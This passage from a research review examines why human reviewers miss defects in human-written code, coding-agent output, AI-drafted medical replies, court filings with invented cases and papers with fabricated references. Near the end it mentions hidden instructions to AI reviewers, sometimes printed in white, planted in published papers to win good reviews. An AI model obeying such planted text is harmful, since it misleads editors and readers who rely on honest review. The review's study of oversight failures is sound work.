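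Some of the 60 people who never found the vulnerability in their code lacked the knowledge to do so. One person who missed the SQL injection, for example, had not known that it was a vulnerability. But among those with the missing number check, more people blamed a lack of attention (ten) or a focus on other aspects of the code (nine) than a lack of knowledge or experience (six). Eight had thought that the ordinary bug was the vulnerability, and some of them may never have looked again, because the second review was optional for anyone who believed they had already found it. The 60 are therefore an upper limit on the number who could not have recognised the flaw.

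The 20 who succeeded are also an imperfect measure of inattention, because the extra time may have helped some of them. Everyone who looked again had also been warned, and no comparison group got a second look without the warning.

The ordinary bug was there to check whether participants were making an effort. About half of them found it in the first review, and finding it had no clear relationship with finding the vulnerability. If most of those who missed the vulnerability had been barely reading, they should have missed the bug too. Finding the bug also didn't seem to stop people from finding the vulnerability, as it would in a subsequent search miss.

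Nobody found the ordinary bug for the first time during the second review. The warning may have narrowed the reviewers' attention to security, or those who could find the bug may have already done so.

### Does looking for one thing cost another?

Telling reviewers to focus on security is less useful than it seems if it makes them miss more ordinary bugs. The 2022 experiment can't show whether this happens, because the researchers had removed every other fault they could find from the code. Two earlier experiments come closer to testing it, although neither gave reviewers a narrow assignment.

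In *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019), Spadini, Palomba and colleagues varied the order in which reviewers saw code. A change to a program often comes with tests, which are short pieces of code that run the program and check the results. The program's own code is called production code. Some programmers recommend reading the tests first, because they show what the production code is supposed to do. In more than 150 reviews by 92 developers, the review tool showed either the tests first, the production code first, or only the production code. Reviewers who had both could switch between them with a button. The researchers told all the reviewers to look for both bugs and maintainability problems, such as a misleading name or wrong documentation. The table shows the average share of the planted defects they found.

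| Shown first | Bugs in production code | Maintainability problems in production code | Bugs in tests | Maintainability problems in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 28% | 8% | 40% | 18% |
| Production code | 33% | 21% | 17% | 13% |
| Production code only | 28% | 18% | – | – |

Reviewers who saw the tests first found more of the bugs in the tests and fewer of the maintainability problems in the production code. The other differences, including how long people took, were not significant. The rate of finding maintainability problems fell by about 60%, from 21% to 8%. The paper's figure of "71% fewer chances" again refers to odds.

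Some reviewers may never have pressed the button, and Spadini and colleagues could not be sure that everyone had used it properly. That could explain why reviewers who saw the production code first missed bugs in the tests. It doesn't explain the missed maintainability problems well, because reviewers who never opened the production code would also have missed its bugs, and the tests-first group found nearly as many of those bugs as the others did. Having more to read doesn't explain the missed maintainability problems either, because reviewers who saw the production code first also had the tests to read, and they did no worse than those who had only the production code.

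A change in attentional set would fit the pattern better. Tests check what a program does, so reading them first may lead reviewers to judge the production code by its behaviour and pay less attention to how it is written. But the experiment did not test this explanation, and the result depends on very few defects. One code change contained two planted maintainability problems and the other contained three, and reviewers found them much more often in one change than in the other.

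The other experiment used a comment to direct attention to one kind of bug. Reviewers can normally see earlier reviewers' comments, and *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested whether this biases them. Each of 85 developers reviewed one of two code changes. Both changes contained two bugs of the same type and a third of a different type. For about half of the developers, the review opened with a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type.

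In the first change, both bugs involved "null", which the Java programming language uses to mark a missing value. Code that receives a null where it expects a number can crash. Reviewers rarely check for nulls in values passed from elsewhere in the program, because they assume the other code has already checked. In the second change, both were corner-case bugs, which reviewers routinely look for.

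| Comment pointed to | Remaining bug | Found with comment | Found without comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing null check | Same type | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Missing null check | Other type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Corner-case bug | Same type | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Corner-case bug | Other type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The comment about the null check strongly affected whether reviewers found the other missing check. They surely knew what null was, and several who missed the bug said they don't generally check for it. So the comment seems to have changed what they considered worth checking. The comment about a corner case had no clear effect, presumably because reviewers were already looking for corner cases.

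Spadini and colleagues conclude that such comments act as reminders and do not stop people from finding other bugs. The claim that they act as reminders is well supported, at least for the null check, but the claim about other bugs is not, because in both code changes the people who saw a comment found the other type of bug less often. Neither difference was significant, but the combined detection rate was 63% with a comment and 71% without one. Because the groups were small, that result is compatible with anything from a loss of almost 30 percentage points to a gain of about 10. The researchers argue that any effect would be trivial even if a larger study confirmed it, but a fall from 82% to 67%, as in the first code change, would matter to a company relying on the review.

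A comment is also a much weaker distraction than an assignment. Everyone in this experiment was still told to find as many bugs as possible, whereas a reviewer assigned to check one property can ignore the rest. Measuring how many defects reviewers miss because of a narrow assignment would take the same direct test that proofreading research still needs, in which one piece of code contains both kinds of defect and each reviewer is assigned to check for only one.

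### What experience predicted

All four experiments recorded participants' experience, and their years of work as programmers predicted very little. They were not significantly related to finding the vulnerabilities in either Braz experiment or the bugs in the experiment on comments. In the experiment on reading tests first, more experienced professionals found fewer maintainability problems. Each step up a six-step scale of experience lowered the odds of finding one by about a quarter. Spadini and colleagues suggest that professionals concentrate on whether the code works. If so, experience had narrowed their attentional set, as it may have done for the fingerprint analysts who missed the large gorilla.

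How often people review code was a somewhat better predictor. In the 2021 experiment, frequent reviewers were more likely to find the vulnerability before the warning. In the experiment on comments, they were more likely to find the null bug in the second code change. But review frequency made no clear difference in the 2022 experiment or for the other bugs in the experiment on comments.

The most consistent predictor of finding a planted vulnerability was a self-reported habit of actively considering vulnerabilities when writing code. In both Braz experiments, people who reported this habit were more likely to find one. This was true of either vulnerability in the first review of 2021 and of the leaking error message in 2022. The habit did not significantly predict finding the weak hash once the analysis accounted for other characteristics.

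These are correlations, and the analyses tested many characteristics at once, sometimes about 20. At the usual threshold for significance, testing 20 irrelevant characteristics would produce one false positive on average. The correlation with the habit is more credible than the others because it appeared in two separate experiments, though both relied on people's descriptions of themselves.

The 2022 results also give almost no evidence on whether experience helps people notice a leak they are not looking for, because 54 of the 55 people who found it had been told to focus on security. The two security engineers who tried the review beforehand and found both flaws had also been told to do so. The only person to find the leak without that instruction worked at a bank whose staff get warning emails when sensitive information, such as card numbers, ends up in a log.

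## Experiments on people reviewing AI-generated code and text

In the code review experiments described above, people wrote the code. In newer experiments, people check work that came from an AI system, or that they believe did. None of these experiments varied which property reviewers were told to check, so, like the proofreading and code review experiments, they don't directly test whether checking for one thing makes reviewers miss other defects. They can still show how often people approve defective AI work, at what stage their checking fails, and whether expertise helps.

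### Silent defects from a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to build six small Python functions with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits program files by itself. Participants received written requirements for each function and asked the agent for it, and the agent wrote the code straight into the file. They could then read the code, change it, run it on their own inputs, or question the agent about it. They had to run a set of tests and could move on only once the code passed. They saw the test results but not the tests, and the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functionality.

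The researchers controlled what the agent first produced. In two of the six tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it contained a blatant defect, which made the tests fail and was exposed by a comment. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which passed the visible tests and gave no outward sign of failure.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 silent-defect tasks (39%). This count excludes one participant's last silent-defect task, on which they did nothing. The last column of the table shows how confident participants were, on a scale from 1 to 5, that their final version met all the requirements.

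| What the function should do | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Leaves out members who already appear in another class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading in the file, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
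| Queue members by when they asked to join | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Merge tags that differ only in capital letters | Separates them again while sorting | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Add up each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

The overall rate of 39% means little on its own, because a different choice of defects could have produced almost any figure. The hardest defect to spot was a `<=` where the program needed `<`.

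All participants were asked to submit a function that met every requirement, so the silent defects were part of what they were supposed to check. These defects were unexpected only for participants who were checking something narrower. One participant reported assuming that the solution was correct once the tests had passed. This is similar to what happens in laboratory experiments when people told to follow squares follow black objects instead.

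The experiment also had no full-attention control, in which participants would see two back-to-back classes and say whether the program should merge them. Some of the 11 people who failed the task involving back-to-back classes may have misunderstood the requirement, in which case inattention would not explain their failure.

### Where the checking broke down

The billing task shows how somebody can check a function several times and learn nothing about its defect. The function had to count approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancellations. The defective version ignored refunds too. Here is an invented version of it:

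```python
for c in charges:
    if c.status == "approved":
        totals[c.member] += c.amount
    elif c.status in ("refunded", "cancelled"):
        continue
```

A participant could find the defect by comparing the fourth line with the brief. To find it by running the code, they would need the right input:

| Charges entered | Correct total | Total from the defective code |
|---|---|---|
| $40 approved | $40 | $40 |
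| $40 approved, $15 cancelled | $40 | $40 |
| $40 approved, $40 refunded | $0 | $40 |

The first test is routine. The second is sensible, since a program could easily count a cancelled charge by mistake, but it can't reveal this defect. Only the third produces a wrong total, and the participant still has to realise that $40 is wrong.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got on each silent-defect task, using their messages to the agent, the inputs they tried, and video where the meaning was unclear. Some of this took judgement. A second researcher who classified about a quarter of the material agreed with the first 75% of the time. The 71 tasks ended as follows:

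| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Checked for a plausible error, but not this one | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed it in some other way | 2 |

If producing revealing output counts as looking, and fixing the defect counts as reporting it, the three stages of a successful review become:

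produced revealing output: 35/71 = 49%

recognised the defect, given that output: 30/35 = 86%

fixed it, given recognition: 26/30 = 87%

These multiply to 37%, and the two other fixes bring the total to 39%. Most of the failures came at the first stage. In the chest X-ray study, by contrast, clinicians had looked at most of the nodules they missed. But the two measures aren't equivalent, because a participant who read the faulty line carefully, judged it correct and ran nothing counts here as never having produced the evidence. Some of the first-stage failures may therefore be failures of recognition.

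Asking participants to check more would probably have helped little, because they already went beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks. Many of these extra checks were too general to expose the defect. Participants reran the supplied example, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. One pasted in the instructions and asked the agent to handle edge cases, leaving the agent to work out what might be wrong. But on the tags task, another participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the function ignored capital letters, tried it, and saw the function fail.

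### Confidence, warnings and experience

People who missed a silent defect were usually confident that there was none. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 failed tasks with valid ratings. Confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first three tasks, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the last three). A company therefore could not use such ratings to decide which approvals to review again.

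Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. They gave these ratings afterwards, though, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

Time spent on a task is similarly hard to interpret. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong, but some of the extra five minutes must have gone to repairing the defect and testing the repair. On the tasks they got right, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), which would fit careful reading. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably separate successes from failures.

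After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had actually performed. Participants had fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) before this feedback, and they fixed 18 of 35 (51%) after it. They went beyond the required tests about equally often in both rounds. The clearest improvement was in recognising defects that their output exposed, which participants did in 11 of 15 such tasks in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

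One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well on made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Seeing the results therefore worked somewhat like the question asked after the critical trial in the laboratory. But everyone saw their results, so practice could explain part of the improvement. Participants' average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, even though they now had evidence that they could be confidently wrong.

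Seeing a blatant defect did not seem to make participants more likely to fix silent ones overall. They fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a blatant one and 40% of those that came after. The timing may have mattered, though. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after the blatant one, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success may be enough to restore people's trust.

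They call this finding suggestive because it rests on 12 participants in the first group and six in the second. The evidence may be weaker than that because the reported figures are inconsistent. A rate of 40% implies 14 fixes out of 35, but the two groups' fixes, 12 and 1, total 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, its rate becomes 2 of 11 (18%), and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 14% of the time. The two groups also faced mostly different tasks, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

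Participants who knew Python better fixed more of their silent defects. The six self-described beginners fixed 16.7% (about 2 of 12 tasks), the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% (about 18 of 46), and the seven advanced programmers 57.1% (about 8 of 14). The true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 45% for beginners and from 33% to 79% for advanced programmers, even if we treat each person's two tasks as independent. The upward trend is barely statistically significant (p = 0.041).

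How often people handed multistep tasks to AI agents had no detectable effect on how many silent defects they fixed. Frequent use may teach people how to get work out of agents but not which errors to expect, particularly if they never learn of most of the errors they miss.

Proficiency seems to have helped more clearly here than years of work did in the experiments on human-written code. The defects may explain this, since a good Python programmer can work out what a loop does with a repeated entry, and participants knew from the brief what it should do. So proficiency may have helped people understand the code without making them more likely to notice things they weren't looking for. One participant admitted accepting code because they understood the expected output, even though they didn't understand all of the implementation. Beginners were not correspondingly less confident, so a manager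 could not rely on them to ask for help.

These were short exercises with no consequences, and one participant said they would have checked more if the task had been serious. But participants also knew that researchers were watching them through eye-tracking glasses and that the tests were incomplete, which is more warning than most people get at work.

### Code with an AI label

Reviewers may also behave differently just because they believe an AI system wrote the code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* isolated the effect of this belief. Its 32 participants, from 20 organisations, each reviewed four Python files in which comments labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. People had written all of the code, and the passages labelled for some participants were unlabelled for others. Any difference must therefore come from the label or from chance, not from the code's style.

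The label made people look for longer, mainly at complicated passages. It added about 5 seconds to a six-line passage that normally took about 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds to a 25-line passage, an increase of 60%. Their eyes still moved the same distance between pauses, and the researchers concluded that people were spending more time without reviewing more thoroughly.

That conclusion goes slightly too far. The distance measures the spacing between the places where a reader stops, so it can reveal skimming, but not whether a reader who spends longer at each stop is thinking harder about what the line does. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score whether anyone found them, and they told participants that they would not assess performance. The experiment therefore does not show whether the extra seconds led to more detections.

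In interviews, 12 of the 32 participants said that the label changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI systems more expected the logic to be sound, so they looked for poor readability and departures from the project's conventions, while those with less trust focused on the logic. The assignment had not changed, but the label seems to have given these reviewers different attentional sets. If they described themselves accurately, a reviewer who trusts AI systems should be more likely to miss a logical error in code labeled as AI-written than in the same code without the label.

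The label also displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Seven participants treated the prompt as a requirement and looked back and forth between it and the code. This is a good way to check whether the AI system did what somebody asked. But for the function that exports customer records, the prompt would include sorting by last name and nothing about passwords. A reviewer who compares the code with the prompt is therefore doing a narrow check, even though nobody told them to limit their review.

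*Same Scrutiny, More Time* describes an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and co-authors, in which people who believed that a machine had written a change shifted their gaze from the code to its tests. When Spadini's reviewers saw tests first, they found fewer maintainability problems in the production code. Labelling a change as machine-written might have the same effect if it draws reviewers' attention to the tests, though neither study checked this.

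### Watching an agent work

Some AI agents operate websites for people by clicking and typing, while a person watches and can intervene. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the person notices when a website takes advantage of the agent. They built mock shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern, a design that steers people into something they might not otherwise choose. A typical example is a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data.

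Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and supervised an AI agent on eight others, without knowing that the study was about dark patterns. To supervise, they watched a recording of OpenAI's agent Operator doing the task. They could pause the recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip the rest to show disagreement.

Supervision worked well in some ways. People avoided the harmful default settings in 80% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 33% of those they did themselves. For trick questions, the rates were 82% and 45%. Tang and colleagues write that supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show that the rate rose for ten dark patterns, stayed at 100% for four, and fell for two. Each rate comes from only about a dozen people.

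Supervisors sometimes avoided the dark patterns without noticing them. Many stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and this protected them even from dark patterns they had not seen. Operator also asked for confirmation before some sensitive actions. A study that counted only outcomes would have overestimated how much people noticed.

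In interviews, several participants said they paid attention only to what the agent had chosen. Four looked at the product it selected and overlooked manipulative claims about other products, and two inspected only the one tab it opened. One participant said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunneling. It closely resembles an attentional set, except that the agent's actions determine what the person is prepared to notice.

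The figures support this less strongly than the interviews do. Participants said they had not noticed a dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did themselves, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants, like the students who never plotted their data, also missed things that were never in view, so inattention is not the only explanation. They were watching a recording, so they could see only what Operator had put on the screen and could not open the other tabs.

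The supervisors also had extra work. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its actions, and eight participants said they missed things because they were switching between the two. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. People don't read the small print while they are working out whether the agent picked the cheapest item.

This study comes closer than the others to changing what people focused on, because supervising an agent is a different job from buying something. But it also changed how much people could see, how much they had to follow and how they could intervene. To isolate the effect of the assignment, researchers could show two groups the same recording, asking one group to check that the agent buys the right product and the other to check what it agrees to on the customer's behalf.

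### Messages and notes that AI systems draft for doctors

Some of the best evidence on AI-generated text comes from medicine. Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the erroneous drafts. Each erroneous draft got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

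Every physician had the same broad task of turning the draft into a reply fit to send, so the experiment does not show whether a narrower task would have led them to miss more errors. It also counted an error as missed if it remained in the edited reply, which does not distinguish physicians who never saw the error from those who saw it and thought it harmless. No group edited similar replies from a colleague, so the results can't show that the physicians missed these errors because a machine had written the drafts.

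The errors included both false statements and harmful omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that Biro's physicians caught both at roughly the same rate, while the AI models that Fox and colleagues tested as checkers did much worse on omissions. Physicians might have been expected to catch omissions less often too, because a reviewer can find one only by knowing what should be there. Overlooking an omission is also not inattentional blindness in the strict sense, since there is nothing on the page to notice.

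The published totals are consistent with this. Twenty physicians had 80 chances to miss an error, and two-thirds of 80 is about 53. If at least 13 physicians missed the error in each of the four drafts, that accounts for at least 52 misses, so no error can have been much harder to catch than the others. But the comparison covers only four erroneous drafts, so it is weak evidence about omissions and false statements in general. A physician might easily notice that a reply about chest pain doesn't mention calling an ambulance, and just as easily miss a wrong dose.

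Omissions matter because they are common. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-drafted clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. AI-drafted replies to patients can have similar gaps and still read well. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real conversations, in which AI drafts often skipped follow-up questions that a physician would have asked.

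Clinicians' own notes are also incomplete. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections of consultations, and found at least one important discrepancy between every note and its transcript. The averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, missing facts accounted for more than half of the discrepancies of all grades. Some of these omissions may be reasonable, because a good note is shorter than a conversation. Still, an error rate for AI notes means little without an error rate for human notes judged by the same standard.

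AI systems also add false information. In a companion audit, Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial products that listen to a consultation and draft the note. Two of the products produced notes of telephone calls that described a physical examination, which is impossible by telephone. This error closely resembles the sentence about the patient's pupils that most of Kates's physicians missed in a scan report. Most medical notes include a normal-sounding examination, so a reader has to consider how the consultation took place to see that this one is impossible.

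Studies in working clinics tend not to measure whether clinicians detect errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counted 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live trials, clinicians seldom used the drafts, and they nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. These findings are not necessarily more reassuring than Biro's, because the trials commonly measured how much of the text clinicians changed, and a physician can shorten a reply or make it warmer without correcting a dangerous sentence in it.

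### Does fluent output hide defects better?

Many people suspect that AI systems make mistakes that are unusually hard to spot. Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that this is true of AI-generated code. His argument has four parts with different implications.

A programmer who works without AI has to understand a program before they can usefully change it, and if they don't, the change fails and they find out. Someone who accepts an AI-written change that passes its tests gets no such signal. People also judge their own understanding badly. For example, students think they can explain how a sewing machine works until somebody asks them to. Spinellis infers that junior programmers are at greater risk, which fits the results for proficiency and confidence in the coding agent experiment.

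These two points explain why it is risky for an AI system to replace the author. They don't show that AI-written code is harder to review than a colleague's, because a reviewer could always approve a colleague's code without understanding it. But a human author should already understand the code before the review begins, while the reviewer of AI-written code may be the first person to understand it.

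Spinellis argues that human programmers go wrong in many ways, including slips, overload and overconfidence, and that a reviewer who thinks differently can often detect the resulting errors. A language model, by contrast, generates a series of probable next words, so its code looks plausible even when it is faulty. Spinellis also points to automation bias, which makes people less likely to detect what the machine got wrong or left out.

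The argument about probable words is suggestive but incomplete. It is most convincing when the usual way to write something is wrong for the program. For example, keeping the first record for each machine is a natural way to remove duplicates, and it fails only if the file isn't in chronological order. But human programmers also use familiar patterns where they don't belong, and their code looks plausible too. Spinellis offers no experiment comparing human code with AI-generated code.

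Some evidence supports parts of the mechanism. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a comparison by Kaur and co-authors of ten replies written by doctors and ten written by GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. Health professionals rated the model's replies as more readable and empathetic, but found no significant difference in accuracy. If readers tend to take readability as a sign of accuracy, they would overestimate the accuracy of replies like these. The Moses illusion is consistent with this, since it weakens when a question is harder to process. However, Kaur's participants were rating replies, not looking for errors.

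Across experiments, detection rates don't obviously differ between AI-generated and human-written work. Without a reminder about security, reviewers found between 3% and 65% of the planted vulnerabilities in human-written code, depending on the flaw. Participants in the coding agent experiment fixed between 8% and 75% of the silent defects, depending on the task. Peer reviewers found about 30% of the major errors in human-written papers, and physicians corrected about a third of the erroneous AI drafts. The experiments differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the figures show that detection varies widely with the kind of defect, so an effect of fluency would have to be very large to be noticeable in this comparison.

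None of these experiments compared how often people catch equivalent defects in AI and human work. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* varied the label but used only human code and did not measure how well participants detected defects. The coding agent experiment and Biro's used only output that participants knew came from AI. A better experiment would vary both who produced the work and who reviewers think produced it. If fluency hides defects, reviewers should miss more of them in AI-written work, whatever the label says. If automation bias is responsible, they should miss more in work labeled as AI-written, whoever wrote it.

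Such an experiment would need many more people than those run so far. With one defect per person, it would need about 170 reviewers in each group to reliably detect a fall in the detection rate from 50% to 35%. The missing test of the assigned property would also need groups of about this size.

Researchers who plant the same error in an AI-written function and a human-written one control its difficulty, but they also remove what worries Spinellis, which is the plausibility of mistakes that AI systems make by themselves. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, by contrast, 22 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco reviewed AI and human summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing which were which, and looked for inaccuracies, omissions and invented details. This design can show which kind of summary reviewers find more errors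 in, but not how many they miss, unless someone already knows what is wrong with each summary. To test the fluency argument convincingly, researchers would have to collect mistakes that people and AI systems made on the same assignments, have specialists identify them using the source material, and then give the work to ordinary reviewers.

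## Records of defects that passed review in real use

People also miss defects in AI work outside experiments, and some of these defects are later found in court filings, published papers and software. Nobody planted them, and the people who let them through had real clients, readers and users. But a record exists only if somebody eventually found the defect, and it rarely shows what the reviewer was doing at the time.

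### Invented cases in court filings

When lawyers ask an AI system for earlier court decisions that support their arguments, it sometimes invents them, complete with names, dates and quotations. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few in which AI use was only alleged. The list had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

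In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a client suing an airline over a personal injury used ChatGPT to research their response to a motion to dismiss. They said they used it because their subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. Their response cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the client's lawyers defended them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

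Before filing a brief, a lawyer presumably checks that it answers the other side's argument, reads well and meets the deadline. More attentive reading would not have been enough to catch the invented citations, because they look exactly like real ones until someone looks them up in a legal database, which is easy to do. Missing them is therefore more a failure to verify than a failure to notice, unlike missing the password line in the customer export function, which a reviewer can see is wrong just by reading it. Inattention also cannot explain Castel's finding that the lawyers consciously avoided the truth after others raised the problem.

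Somebody caught every error on Charlotin's list, usually an opponent or a judge who looked up the citation. If more opponents and judges start checking, the list will grow even if filings contain no more fabrications than before. A fall in the number of cases is hard to interpret for the same reason. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports such a fall worldwide in the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may have become more careful, AI systems may fabricate less, or courts may have stopped remarking on fabrications.

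The list also can't show whether expertise helps, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were made by lawyers and how many by people representing themselves. Vaquill counts 587 American entries involving lawyers and 885 involving people representing themselves. Lawyers clearly miss defects too, and their entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Some had used research products made for lawyers and may have assumed that the product had already checked its output, which would be automation bias.

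Charlotin also offers an automated reference checker, so he has an interest in the problem looking serious, but this matters less because other people can read the court decisions behind his entries. Narrower British counts confirm that the problem recurs. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed cases by 28 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026. Those 25 include other problems with AI, such as a police officer's use of Copilot to write a victim's statement.

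Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. Detecting a misrepresented case requires reading the decision, so courts probably overlook more of these than the figures suggest.

### Invented references in published papers

Scientific papers have the same problem. Peer reviewers presumably concentrate on a paper's methods, results and originality, and they miss most of the major errors that researchers plant even in those areas. They can verify a reference by searching for its title, but the largest audit of biomedical papers covered 125.6 million references in 2.47 million papers, or about 51 per paper. At a minute each, checking them all would take most of an hour, and reviewers may never have considered it part of their job.

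The invented citations are also plausible. *Fabricated citations*, which reproduces part of the audit's text, describes them as often correctly formatted and attributed to real researchers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, gives an example where the title and venue belonged to a real publication but every listed author was wrong. A reviewer who searched for that title would have found a paper and might not have checked the authors.

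Sometimes a fabricated citation is discovered by the person it names as author. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who works on detecting fabricated papers, received an automatic notice that the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that he did not recognise the reference, whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. A dental reviewer would have had to look the reference up to see that it was wrong.

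Maxim Topaz and his colleagues at Columbia University carried out the biomedical audit with software that checked references against databases. About one in 277 papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The rate was one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) points out that the audit does not prove that AI invented all of these references. Some could come from paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake papers, or from deliberate manipulation.

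*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 invented references, whereas Topaz's team found 4,046 in just over three years. Both audits covered about 2.5 million papers, but Topaz's team verified only references with a standard identifier, which an invented paper may well lack. The higher estimate also includes papers on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which may not have gone through peer review, so many of the invented references may never have got past a reviewer.

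Some of the most widely reported counts come from companies that sell detection tools. GPTZero, which makes AI-text detection software, scanned papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that GPTZero's staff checked what the software had flagged and confirmed 100 invented references in 53 papers. Three to five reviewers had read each of those papers. *Nature* worked with another company, Grounded AI, on a sample of more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers. The Slop's *Tens of thousands of scientific papers now cite sources that don’t exist* reports that they confirmed an invalid reference in 65 of them, and that the same rate across all publications from 2025 would mean more than 110,000 affected publications.

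Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026, *HalluCitation Matters*) searched every paper from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found invented references in nearly 300. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% to 2.59% in a year, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

| Papers | Who counted | Share with an invented or invalid reference |
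|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | GPTZero | 1.1% |
| Five large publishers, 2025 | *Nature* and Grounded AI | about 1.6% |
| Three language-technology conferences, 2025 | Sakai and colleagues | 2.6% |
| Biomedical papers, 2025 | Topaz and colleagues | 0.2% |
| Biomedical papers, early 2026 | Topaz and colleagues | 0.4% |

The companies' figures fall within the range of the independent ones, so there is no sign that they are inflated. But this is a weak check because the teams examined different papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* is not a better check, because it took GPTZero's list as given. Checking by hand can greatly reduce the count. In *Testing Our Foundations*, researchers started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as invented, in 14 papers, though they were deliberately cautious about calling a reference invented.

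Leftover chatbot phrases are better evidence of inattention than invented references are, because a reviewer can see that "as an AI language model" doesn't belong in a paper without looking anything up. Such phrases are the closest equivalent in the published literature to the gorilla in inattentional blindness experiments. Searching for them gives only a minimum count of papers containing chatbot text, because an author can delete the phrase and leave the rest. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a related trace, instructions to AI reviewers that ended up in published papers. These instructions show that a human reviewer missed something only if they were visible, and an author can hide them by printing them in white.

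### Faults in AI-written code

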